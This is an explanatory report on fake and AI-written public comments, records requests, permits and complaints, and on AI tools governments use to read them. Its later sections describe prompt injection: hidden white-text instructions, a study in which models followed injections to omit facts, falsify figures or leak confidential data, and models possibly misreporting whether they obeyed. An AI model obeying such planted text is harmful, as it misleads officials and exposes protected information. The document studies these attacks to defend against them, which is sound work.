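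Her findings also don't show that the fakes affected the repeal. According to the internal documents, the campaign was meant to give Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, "volume and intellectual cover" for a repeal he already favoured. If so, it didn't matter much whether anyone at the FCC read the letters, because Pai only needed a large number to cite.

### Weiss's machine-written comments

The 2017 campaigns mostly reused the same text, which is why Pew's researchers could find the copies. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate who had been studying how advocacy groups influence policy, tested what would happen if a campaign didn't reuse text. He told the Harvard Gazette (2020) that he wanted federal agencies to understand the risk.

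Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, describes a program that used publicly available AI to write comments on a proposed change to Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The program wrote each comment from scratch instead of swapping words in a template. It submitted 1,001 comments through the federal website, and Weiss stopped when they made up more than half of the 1,810 total. He then told the agency and withdrew them. Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019) reports that the website had blocked one of the internet addresses he was using but let the others continue.

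Weiss also tested whether people could recognise the bot-written comments. He recruited 108 people who had passed a qualifying test in spotting such text and gave them 26 comments, some written by people and some by his program. They were right 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. If all 108 judged every comment, their 2,808 judgements are enough to rule out any real skill on those 26. But 26 comments is a small sample, and the participants saw only the text. An official could also have checked when the comments arrived and from where, and the blocked address suggests that such records revealed more than the text did.

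Weiss had to build his own program, but since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, anyone has been able to get a passable letter from a chatbot. Two months later, a paper from the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) judged ChatGPT "unlikely to introduce novel problems" to notice and comment, given the existing safeguards. This was partly fair, since the fraud of 2017 had needed no chatbot, but it underestimated how easy it would become to make every letter different. Commercial campaign platforms now advertise this as a service.

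The question Weiss asked his participants is also less useful now. In 2019 a machine-written comment was almost certainly fake, but many real people now write theirs with a chatbot. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report from June that some agencies are considering systems to screen out text that AI may have written. Even a perfect screen would reject those honest comments and accept a form letter that a person wrote and a lead generator sent in a dead man's name.

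### Heating rules in California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on rules that would have charged manufacturers a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Most items on the board's agenda draw fewer than ten comments, but the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules before the vote. The board rejected them seven to five.

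The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that has called itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, which appears in Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, used public records requests to trace them. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had already taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored article. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

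District staff were suspicious well before the press was. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick sending address. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district then contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three said they knew nothing about it.

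Five replies are too few to show that 60% of the 20,000 emails were false. Even if the five were a random sample of everyone named, the true share could be anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because people who find a stranger's opinion under their own name have more reason to reply than people who did click "send". A few of those who deny writing may also have forgotten a form they filled in on their phone. Both effects would make the false share look too high, but it could also look too low, because invented people can't reply.

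A larger survey would need about 385 replies to estimate the share of false emails to within five percentage points. If only 3% of people answer, the district would have to contact some 13,000. Even then, people who replied might differ from those who didn't, so it would be better to keep phoning a small random sample until most of them had answered. Nastri told the board in March 2026 that the district was considering a "more aggressive" check.

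The three denials are enough to justify an investigation. CiviClick's own records would presumably settle more than any survey, because a log of who clicked, and when, would show whether people agreed to send the messages. Chazz Clevinger, the company's chief executive, said it had contacted over half a million people from its database of advocates, so about one in 25 would have agreed to send a message. That rate is plausible for people who had signed up for such campaigns before.

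The role of AI is also unproven. Clevinger later denied that CiviClick had used AI to generate messages in this campaign, though he confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. A Sierra Club adviser said he was "highly skeptical" of the denial.

It is harder to judge whether the emails changed the outcome. Insiders at the agency told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, which rejected the rules seven to five, so two members changing sides would have passed them. But the board had other reasons for caution. Klink's side counted almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups among the opponents, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people also joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs.

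Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that in March 2026 California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate the campaign. Takemura, writing that spring, found that nobody had opened a formal investigation.

A smaller campaign targeted the Bay Area Air District, which regulates air pollution around San Francisco, using a different platform, Speak4, that also advertises AI features. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign* (2026) identifies the organiser as the Common Sense Coalition, an industry association backed by the Bay Area Council. The *San Francisco Chronicle* found at least ten people who said they had not authorised the emails in their names. Entangled Text's *AI software sent 85 fake letters* (2026) puts the number of fake letters at 85 or more, but its headline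 overstates the evidence. The campaign sent 85 form letters, of which ten have been disowned, and it is unclear how many of the other named senders were asked.

Ohio had a similar dispute in 2023, when residents said that letters supporting oil and gas drilling under state parks had used their names without permission. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails that appeared to come from constituents and supported a gas pipeline. The constituents had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. CiviClick had produced those emails too. The commissioners found out only because they replied, and an agency that receives 20,000 comments seldom replies to them.

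### A permit docket in New Mexico

The most thorough recent examination of a docket concerns Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI in southern New Mexico that needs an air quality permit. In June 2026, three residents told the news site Source NM that canvassers had approached them about the project, and that they had said they were sceptical or opposed. The canvassers asked for their email addresses, supposedly to send more details, and soon afterwards each resident received an automatic email thanking them for their comment to the state, according to News From The States.

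That receipt exposed the case. Regulations.gov doesn't require an email address, so someone whose name a campaign used there might never find out.

By August people had notified the state's environment department of about 42 comments that might be fraudulent, out of more than 17,500. Then the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had his office analyse the whole docket, which it put at 17,419 comments. The results, which he sent to the department in October, suggest a far bigger problem than the complaints did. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns*, reports three patterns:

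- Between 10,000 and 10,600 comments contained the same letter in favour of the project. They came from about 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent only one comment, but most gave phone numbers from outside New Mexico.
- About 4,700 comments, most of them against the permit, came from just 17 internet addresses.
- One computer sent 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations. Several of the officials said they had not written or approved them.

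The first two groups make up about 85% of the docket, and either could have an innocent explanation. Thousands of comments from a handful of addresses could come from one person inventing commenters, or from an environmental group forwarding its members' comments through its own server. The form letters could come from real supporters, though it is odd that so many people with out-of-state phone numbers would care about a New Mexico air permit. Only in the third group have people denied writing the comments submitted in their names.

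Torrez wrote that his letter "does not establish who is responsible for any particular comment" or what anyone intended, but he concluded that many of the comments did not come from "members of the public acting on their own". That description could include willing supporters who signed a form letter on a campaign's website, an ordinary practice in mass comment campaigns. Oracle acknowledged allegations about "a small number" of submissions and said that the project's website had passed on every comment it received, including hundreds from opponents.

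Torrez asked the department to set the suspicious comments aside, mark them as unverified, and consider reopening the comment period if nobody can verify them. His investigation continues.

### The comment counter on Regulations.gov

A docket's comment count can be inflated without false letters. Until September 2026, Regulations.gov asked people who attached a file whether it contained comments from more than one person or organisation. Those who said yes could enter any number up to 999,999, and the site added it to the docket's total. The system let an organisation deliver a petition in one upload, but the site did not check the number.

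In *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, Haddad and Marcum (2026) tested whether they could inflate the comment count on a notice about managing federal land. On the morning of 16 July the docket showed 310 comments. They submitted one comment with an attachment and entered 999,999 as the number of comments it represented. The next day the count was over a million. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) reports that agencies published an average of 1.52 million comments a year in rulemaking dockets on the site between 2016 and 2025, so this one entry added the equivalent of about two thirds of a year's comments.

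The two researchers were interested in a more prominent docket, on new rules for federal grants that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had proposed in May. The rules would give political appointees more power over what research the government funds. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported 496,769 comments by the July deadline. Advocates treated the number as a measure of public feeling, as in the Environmental Protection Network's press release *Nearly 500,000 Comments Submitted* (2026), issued the day after the deadline. The *New York Times* and other news outlets also reported about 500,000.

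By October the site showed 496,606 comments received and 164,654 posted. The press had apparently overstated the response by a factor of three. Haddad and Marcum's first estimate was too low by about the same factor. In July they thought the true number was probably close to the roughly 50,000 comments OMB had posted by then, with no large backlog, but OMB still had more than 100,000 to post.

Nobody has shown where the extra 330,000 came from. Someone may have typed in a false number, but a group that uploaded a real petition with 330,000 signatures would have left the same gap. The inflated count also did not reverse the direction of opinion. AIP cites an analysis by the news site STAT and university researchers, which found that about 95% of the published comments opposed the rule and 1% supported it.

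The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, removed the question from the form on 4 September. Six days later it rewrote the description of the count to refer to submissions received, including unpublished ones. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, worked out the dates from archived copies of the site's code. They don't know whether their July post prompted the change.

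They also looked for earlier cases by comparing received and posted counts for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. Most matched closely. The strangest exception was a maintenance order for one model of Airbus aircraft, which showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. No one has an obvious reason to fake public interest in that order, so a prank or a typing error seems more likely than a campaign. Other gaps are legitimate. EPA's rule on which waters federal law protects shows 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted, which seems to be largely because EPA posts one sample letter for each mass campaign.

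Removing the question may create more work for officials. A reader who replied to the July post had audited every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and found inflated numbers only from groups that weren't legitimate organisations. Established groups have a reputation to protect. The reader argued that if these groups can no longer deliver a petition in one file, they will send their supporters to the website one by one, and officials will have to deal with many more letters that only add to the count. An agency that sorts comments with AI would then run those letters through the model.

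### How fake volume distorts AI grouping

The reports on these cases don't mention AI tools being used to process the comments, but agencies now use such tools on dockets open to the same tactics. The likely effects can be inferred from how the tools work.

Suppose 1,000 people write their own comments on the proposed solvent ban, 700 for it and 300 against, and the manufacturer adds 20,000 letters against it. If the letters are identical, software that removes duplicates reduces them to one, and 301 of 1,001 comments, or 30%, are against the ban. If every letter is worded differently, as Weiss's were, the software may find no duplicates, in which case 20,300 of 21,000 comments, or 97%, are against it.

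A model is better than older software at recognising that differently worded letters make the same point. Consult, for example, would probably file most of the 20,000 under one theme, such as the fire risk of the substitute. That is the right result for an American agency that wants a list of arguments to answer. But the tool would also count each letter as a separate response, so fire risk would rank first in a British consultation, where the ranking of themes matters more. A stance-labelling tool like the CDC's would produce distorted totals even if every label were correct.

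Fake letters can also crowd out points made by real people. If 20,000 of 21,000 letters are fake, a batch of 200 contains on average fewer than ten genuine ones. A model that lists the main topics in each batch may leave out a mechanic's remark that the substitute corrodes brake parts, because some 190 other letters are about fire. An official who tests the tool by reading 200 random responses would also see, on average, fewer than ten from real people, and would still find that the tool had sorted the responses accurately.

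An agency could respond by merging letters that are similar in meaning as well as in wording, but this would undercount honest people. Neighbours who ask the same chatbot to help them object to the same road will get similar letters, and a strict filter would count forty of them as one. No similarity threshold can solve this, because similarity doesn't show whether each person agreed to send the letter. Identical letters may come from ten thousand willing people, and a single office can vary the letters it writes in other people's names. Bowling's report on New Mexico suggests that sending addresses and times are more informative, although a tool that receives only the text of the comments can't use them.

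False names cause a different problem when a tool or its users give some senders more weight. If staff read stakeholders' responses by hand, as they did in the British water review, they will read a forged letter from a city council carefully, and a summary might report that local governments support the project. The 22 comments from one computer in New Mexico could have done more damage that way than several thousand anonymous ones.

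A comment count can make a summary misleading even when the tool handles every letter correctly. If the software includes the docket's displayed total in the prompt, the model may open its summary with "nearly 500,000 people commented" and then report that 95% were opposed. A reader would naturally conclude that about 475,000 people were opposed, but the 95% describes only the comments that the analysts could read. Journalists and advocates repeated the total without using AI, so a model can't be expected to flag it.

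GSA did not correct the counts on old dockets. In October, the researchers' test docket still showed 1,037,743 submissions received and 4,477 posted, and the grants docket still showed 496,606 received. The new description appears beside those old numbers too, so a tool that looks up the land notice next year will find a clearly labelled official count of more than a million submissions, most of which never existed.

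## Records requests, permit applications and complaints

Inflated comment counts matter in a rulemaking because officials consider the comments together. An office normally handles each records request, permit application or complaint on its own, so a single misleading submission could get its sender a confidential document, a building permit or a cleaner credit report. The potential damage depends largely on what else the AI tool can access, which may be a great deal for a tool that handles records requests.

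### Records requests

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets the public request records from federal agencies. Staff search for records, decide which ones fit the request, black out whatever an exemption protects, such as personal details, and send the rest. OGIS (2025), the federal FOIA ombudsman, reports that 18.6% of agencies responding to an official survey in early 2025 said they used AI or machine learning in this work.

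A *Washington Post* investigation in September 2026 named some of the tools. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection was acquiring one from Google, while the Interior Department used Microsoft's and the Justice Department used Veritone's. The health department, HHS, was developing its own. Employees still review what the tools recommend.

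HHS has since described its pilot in its *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, and Robles (2026) covered it on 30 November in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*. According to the overview, the system identifies duplicates, helps judge which records answer a request, and proposes redactions with a reason for each. It also connects to the department's record systems so staff can search them directly.

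In one test, the system processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions. HHS says that analysts review and approve every suggested redaction. At five seconds each, reviewing this batch would take one person more than 200 hours. HHS also says the system missed no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers "in the pages manually reviewed", which suggests that people checked only some of the pages in this test. HHS reports an error rate below 5% for the records submitted for review so far. If that rate refers to individual redactions, a batch this size could contain up to about 7,400 mistakes.

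Most requesters want only the records they asked for, but a dishonest one might want information the exemptions protect, such as an informant's name or a competitor's trade secret. People use records requests to seek sensitive information even when no AI is involved. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, says campaigners who denied election results flooded local election offices with requests before the 2022 midterms. Some asked for security protocols or the serial numbers of voting machines.

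A manipulated tool could overlook a record that the agency should release, or fail to black out a passage that the agency should protect. A requester who suspects that something is missing can appeal, but the agency cannot undo the disclosure of an informant's name.

### Outside text, confidential data and a way out

A tool can leak secrets when it reads text from outsiders, has access to confidential data and produces output that leaves the office. An attacker can submit text that instructs the tool to include confidential data in its output, which then reaches the attacker. Removing any one of the three conditions makes a leak much less likely. A tool that summarises only public comments has no secrets to leak, even if someone misleads it. If a tool has access to confidential files but its output never leaves the office, a confidential passage that ends up in the wrong document can embarrass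 the staff, but it won't reach the sender.

Records work makes this combination hard to avoid, because the request comes from a stranger, the search has to cover files that nobody has cleared for release, and the purpose is to send something back. Since the agency can't block all outgoing material, it relies on a person to check it. The quality of that check matters more here than in a comment docket, and is harder to maintain when the tool produces eleven redactions per page.

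HHS says its pilot system refers to "case-specific requirements" but does not say whether the model receives the requester's own words or a description written by staff. A staff-written description would be safer, but it would not keep out all outside text because government files contain many letters and attachments from the public.

None of these accounts describes anyone using prompt injection to obtain protected records. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) warns that attackers are already testing the technique to steal sensitive information and that it is probably a growing threat to state and local governments, but the warning is about government AI in general. The risk that records tools could disclose protected records is an inference from how those tools work.

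### Permit applications

A permit applicant writes much of the file that the office checks, including drawings, specifications and test reports, and has a direct stake in the decision. Suppose the solvent's maker applies to build a storage tank, and an AI tool lists which requirements the plans meet. If an injection makes the tool report that the tank is far enough from the road, an engineer who reviews only the failed requirements won't check the distance.

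The company could also state a false distance, but an inspector with a tape measure could catch that, and the false figure would be in the company's own documents. If an injection instead changes only the tool's conclusion, the result looks like the agency's mistake.

There is much less public information about permit tools than about records tools. EPA plans to study AI in permitting, but that doesn't show that it already uses AI there. *PermitGPT* (2026) describes a research prototype that turns a description of a construction project into a list of likely hazards, permits needed and effects on the community, for inspectors or municipal staff to review. *PermitGPT* suggests that small models could do a quick first screening, with more detailed output or human review reserved for complex projects. This would save time, but the applicant's own description helps determine whether a project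 looks complex.

Grant applications raise the same problem. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats the applicant's submission as a document controlled by an adversary and proposes making attempted injections part of the evaluation. Most applicants are honest, but a permit office would be wise to design its tools to treat permit applications the same way. None of these works reports an actual injection in a permit application.

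### An experiment with compliance documents

The closest evidence comes from *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, November 2026), a study of industrial paperwork. The study tested models on six tasks that involved turning source documents into standard forms or reports. In one task, the model summarised a chemical's hazards from the supplier's safety data sheet. In another, it extracted compliance information from a vendor's offer.

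The team created five artificial documents for each task and tested five models. It placed injections either inside the source document or at the end of the prompt. A program searched the output for signs that an injection had worked, such as a phrase that the injection required the model to insert.

The injections succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials, or 65.1%. They succeeded 57.0% of the time when placed inside the source document, where a permit applicant could put one. The success rate depended most on the model. It was 84% to 90% for three small open models from Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for a version of Claude Sonnet. The overall rate is high partly because three of the five models were small. The two commercial models alone would average about 33%.

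The aim of the injection also mattered, as the results for the commercial models show.

| What the injection tried to do | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Override the instructions | 30% | 0% |
| Leave information out | About 63% (calculated from the model's average) | 5% |
| Change true information to false | 100% | 45% |
| Break the required format | 46% | 1% |
| Reveal confidential information | 40% | 2% |

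About 85% of Claude's failures came from injections that changed true information to false. Watson and colleagues suggest that these succeed because an instruction to correct a figure resembles an ordinary request. This is a problem for permits because honest applicants often correct their drawings, and a model that ignored every correction would be useless to them.

The team recommends checking facts against several sources. The office could probably check the tank's distance from the road on a map. The thickness of the tank's wall would be harder to check, because the applicant's documents may be the only source until someone inspects the tank.

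The experiment searched the output for telltale text, which can't always distinguish a model that obeyed an injection from one that merely mentioned it. The team also didn't check whether the output was correct when there was no injection, so some missing information may have been an ordinary omission. The design as published should have produced 4,500 trials, and the paper doesn't explain why the reported number is different. The documents were artificial, and none was a permit application.

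In one answer, Claude warned that the document contained an instruction to change a quoted price to one cent, and gave the real price of $11,040. A clerk would find that warning useful. In another, Claude warned about a suspicious section marked as internal but repeated the confidential reference number in that section. The same thing could happen in a records office if a tool's reason for a redaction revealed the redacted information and the office sent that reason to the requester.

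### Complaints and objections

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards people's complaints to banks, lenders and credit reporting companies, which then reply. It received about 1.66 million complaints in 2023, 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). In 2025, 88% of complaints were about credit or consumer reporting.

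The report says the increases coincide with language models and AI agents that "empower bad actors" to send duplicate and spurious complaints. But it doesn't estimate how many complaints involved AI, and total complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In a separate statement, the CFPB also blames credit repair firms, social media influencers who urge their followers to complain, and new businesses that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores.

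Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025, roughly 8% of those they received, because they suspected fraud. More than 90% of these returns came from one credit reporting company, so the figure mostly reflects that company's view of complaints against it.

There is better evidence that many of the complaints were justified. The three largest credit reporting companies closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with non-monetary relief, a category that includes correcting a credit report, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Some of these complaints may have been wrong, since a company might delete a disputed entry because checking it would cost more. The CFPB also found that companies had interpreted the category differently. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat the growth as mainly fraud, because a complaint about a real error is genuine even if the person used a chatbot to write it.

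The CFPB hasn't disclosed a tool like Consult for reading complaints. Its *AI Compliance Plan* (2025) shows it was still drafting a generative AI policy that September. If it adopted such a tool, a sender might try to have a routine dispute marked as urgent. A misled tool could also dismiss a valid complaint as a duplicate or send it to the wrong company. The CFPB uses complaints to decide where to act, so false ones can misdirect its attention even if no AI reads them. The CFPB reports that spurious complaints have already caused this harm, but its report doesn't describe an injection in a complaint.

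The figures for British planning are less precise. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists consultations on local development plans among the services where AI seems to have made responses longer and more numerous. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* mentions a British service that automatically sends a person's objection to every project under review. If that description is accurate, some of these objections can't contain much about the particular site. An objector who hopes to stop or change a project could benefit from misleading an AI tool into exaggerating an objection or leaving out a neighbour's support. The documented problem so far is the volume and quality of the text, as with the resident who sent more than 500 emails.

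### How growth leads to more AI reading

Schmitz and colleagues looked for similar surges in 12 countries and found 84 that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. In most of these cases, ordinary people acting in good faith had a chatbot write the text and handled the rest themselves. The number of submissions rose in 50 cases, and submissions became longer or more complex in 76. Some letters to German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long.

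A few cases were hostile, including organised campaigns of records requests and challenges to voters' registrations. In Brazil, some people used AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefits. The study doesn't show how much of any surge AI caused. It also can't show how common such surges are, because it included only surges that someone had already blamed on AI.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article reporting that US federal agencies received a record 1.7 million records requests last year. David Cuillier, a researcher at the University of Florida, concluded that AI had written some or all of the text in at least 29% of the requests the Education Department received in July. Some of the growth comes from companies rather than individuals. SmartProcure and Pursuit each send about 180,000 requests a year to government bodies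 across the country. Pursuit and similar startups turn the records into sales leads. The clerk of Panton, a Vermont town of 660 people, said that answering such requests felt like unpaid research at taxpayers' expense.

Full-time FOIA staff at 25 large departments and agencies fell by 16% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years while their backlogs grew by 27%, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The backlog per employee therefore grew by about half, which gives offices in that position an obvious reason to have a model read requests first.

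Governments introduced AI tools explicitly in response to 21 of the 84 surges. Honest use of AI by the public can therefore create more opportunities for dishonest use, because more submissions pass through a model, and an office that adopted the model because it was short of time has little time to check the output. Faster replies might also encourage people to send more, which would keep up the pressure, but this is speculation. So far, the vast majority of the tools handle only one step of the process, and Schmitz and colleagues consider the strain on services moderate.

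Honest AI-written text also makes manipulation harder to recognise. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), guidance from Britain's information regulator, reports that requests written with AI can be long and repetitive, contain misdirected demands, or cite decisions that don't exist. These flaws don't automatically make a request invalid, so a filter that rejected every submission containing a strange demand would turn away people with a legal right to an answer.

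Governments can also respond by making it harder to submit, as they did in 14 of the 84 cases. Australia has considered bringing back fees for records requests. In February 2026 the CFPB began warning people not to complain about a credit report error until they had disputed it with the credit reporting company. The National Consumer Law Center objected in a press release that the new notices make it harder to get help (NCLC, 2026). Schmitz and colleagues found that such hurdles work quickly but deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most and may not stop a determined attacker.

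## Technical defences for reading untrusted submissions

Fees and extra forms may not stop a determined attacker, so an office that uses AI also needs software that can handle a hostile submission safely. Brazil has published an unusually detailed design for this in a technical note on hidden commands in case files, which its Conselho Nacional de Justiça unanimously approved on 9 June 2026. The note only advises the courts and reports no test of the whole design, but most of the design would suit any office that receives files from strangers.

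### The Council's layered design

Before any model runs, software extracts the text of a filing together with its visual properties, such as letter size, colour, contrast with the background and position on the page. Ordinary conversion to plain text discards these properties, which removes the evidence that a sentence was invisible. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) measured the effect of this loss and found that PromptGuard, a Meta detector that received only the extracted text, caught about 25% of the hidden instructions in the paper's test files.

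The software then separates the visible text, which the model uses, from suspicious text such as white letters on a white page. It leaves the suspicious text out of the prompt but saves it and records where it was, so that a person can look at it. The Council would prefer a separate system to do all this preparation, so that the AI tool never opens the original file.

Visible text can contain instructions too, so the system labels each passage with its origin and marks it as untrusted data before passing it to the model.

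The next layers deal with what the model writes. Each tool has a fixed output format. A summary, for example, has fields for the main facts, the requests, the legal grounds, the relevant documents, the disputed points and any uncertainties, preferably with a page reference for each statement. A filter outside the model then checks the output against fixed rules and blocks or flags passwords, sealed information and parts of the court's instructions. It can also stop a tool that is only meant to summarise from writing text that reads like a ruling, such as "julgo procedente" ("I uphold the claim").

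At every stage, the system logs which passages the model used, what it wrote, which versions of the model and prompt were running, which filters were triggered and who made the request. A person reviews the model's output. If the system finds a hidden instruction, the court should certify this in the case file so that both sides know.

### A petition with a hidden line

Suppose a woman sues a bank, saying she never received the loan it wants her to repay. The bank has filed a receipt for the transfer. Her lawyer's petition contains an instruction in white text on page 4 for any AI to leave the receipt out.

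The extraction software records that the line is white on white, and the next step sets it aside. The model summarises the visible petition and the bank's defence, including the receipt. A clerk gets an alert and certifies the discovery in the case file, and the judge decides whether to ask the lawyer for an explanation. The labour courts' tool, Galileu, seems to have done something similar in the Parauapebas case. According to the ruling that approved the CNJ's technical note (*Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000*, 2026), Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspicious text from processing, and the judge checked the filing himself.

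If the early layers of defence miss the line, the model may still treat it as data and ignore it. If the model follows it and omits the receipt from the summary, the fixed format offers some help, because a program could compare the "relevant documents" field with the court's index of the case and detect that a document is missing. These checks would not catch a summary that mentions the receipt but understates its importance, because every field would be filled in, the page references would be correct, and the output filter would find no forbidden words.

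### Leaks and slanted summaries

The Council distinguishes leaks from slanted summaries. A leak contains something the court can define in advance, such as a password or the name of a protected witness, so a program can search for it, but a slanted summary contains nothing comparable to search for. The Council concedes that a summary can look impartial even when a hidden instruction has shaped it, and calls output filtering necessary but not sufficient.

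There is good evidence that fixed rules stop leaks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against more than 20,000 attacks written by an AI system that learned from its failures. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

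However, the experiment measured only leaks, not slanted summaries. Public comments contain few secrets, so for an agency summarising them, the most reliable layer protects against the less important risk.

Records offices have more to gain from the filter, but even there it works only for information that a rule can describe. It is easy to write a rule for tax numbers but much harder to write one for a sentence that identifies an informant as the only nurse on duty that night.

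### Defensive wording in prompts

In a note of 5 May 2026, a month before the Council acted, the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais courts (CIJMG) recommended a much simpler defence, a protective paragraph that tells a model to ignore any command in the case file. A judge can add this paragraph to a prompt at no cost and without waiting for anyone to rebuild the software.

In July CIJAC, the equivalent centre in the state of Acre, endorsed the Minas Gerais note in its *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG nº 19/2026* (2026), along with an 11-point defensive prompt from a federal appeals court. The longer prompt sensibly tells the model to withhold its draft until the user confirms if it finds a serious sign of injection, and to ask the user if a document suggests something different from what they requested.

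Defensive wording is only text in the prompt, and the model may not follow it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports tests of two related defences, one that marks off parts of the prompt and one that repeats the user's instruction after the outside text. Attackers who could adapt beat each one more than 95% of the time. Those attackers had many attempts, and a lawyer filing one petition would probably do worse. The wording is worth adding because it is free, but a court should not rely on it for protection.

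The rest of the Minas Gerais template requires a model that finds an injection to first report who inserted it, its location, its wording and whether the model followed it. The location and wording are useful because a clerk can check them. The model's answer about whether it followed the injection is of little use, since a model that has followed a hidden instruction may not report this accurately.

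The model must then draft the penalty, with the maximum fine and referrals to the bar and to prosecutors. This is hard to reconcile with CIJMG's advice in the same document. CIJMG tells judges never to let an AI weigh evidence or decide the merits of a case, and explains that a judge must warn a party before imposing this fine.

The template also has the model draft a penalty against the party, although the lawyer may have added the line without the client's knowledge, as the lawyer in the Supreme Court appointment case said he had done. If the model mistakes innocent text for an injection, the judge receives a finished penalty against someone who did nothing wrong. The judge can delete it, but a busy judge may find it easier to sign a well-written paragraph than to give the warning that should have come first.

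The Council's approach is better because, when instructions are detected, it advises only certifying what the system found and leaves any penalty to the judge. The two bodies also differ on what to do with hidden text. CIJMG suggests that the state court study filters that remove hidden text and metadata from documents. Removing hidden text would protect the model, but it could destroy innocent text and evidence a judge needs.

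### Detectors and their error rates

A detector is a separate program, often a small model, that looks for injections before the main model receives the text. Every detector trades missed attacks against false alarms. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that caught 65.3% of injections when set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless texts, and 94.8% when set to wrongly flag 1%.

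A detector may perform worse for an agency than its supplier's published results suggest. Meta reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of injections with false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. Jacob and colleagues found that it caught 12.8% of the injections in their own test data, at about the same false-alarm rate. Their figures for their own detector may also be slightly too favourable, because they chose its settings using the test data, which they acknowledge was a mistake. All their training examples were in English.

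Other detectors check whether the text stored in a file matches the text visible on the page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that searches the extracted text for suspicious phrases, makes an image of the part of the page where each one occurs, and reads the image with optical character recognition. It raises an alarm if the phrase is in the file but not in the image. The tool found hidden prompts in all 113 real documents that contained them, and raised three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers.

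The results are impressive, but Murray collected many of the 113 documents by searching the web for well-known injection phrases, which favours a tool that looks for such phrases. The three false alarms came from non-English characters and very small print. Both are common in letters from the public, so a government office would probably see more false alarms. Speed could also be a problem. At the 68 seconds per paper Murray measured on a laptop, 100,000 attachments would take 79 days, although an agency could divide the work among many machines.

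Thienpreecha and Subramanian combined a file's text with its structural properties to detect hidden instructions. Their best detector missed 2 of the 973 files that contained them and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. About half of the harmless files were variants the team built as a harder test, and judging by the published accuracy figures, practically all the false alarms were among these. If real dockets follow the same pattern, false alarms would fall mainly on unusual but lawful files, perhaps including scans and accessible documents. The test files were all computer-generated single pages, and the test didn't include attackers who adapt to the detector.

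Ordinary documents can trigger such rules too. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, ran a scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web, and its rules for hidden text flagged 0.48% of them. They found that existing filters recognise only some of the ways a file's text can differ from what appears on the page. They conclude that the strongest defence is to have the software read an image of each page, provided it does so for every document. The model then gets only what a person would see. This would have kept the white line on page 4 out of the prompt even if nobody had recognised it as an attack, but it would not block visible instructions.

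### False alarms in a docket of 100,000 comments

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 comments, 20 of which contain a hostile instruction, and can run its detector at either of two settings. The rates in the first two rows of this table are invented but close to what Jacob and colleagues measured.

| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile comments caught | 95% | 65% |
| Lawful comments flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
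| Number of hostile comments caught | 19 | 13 |
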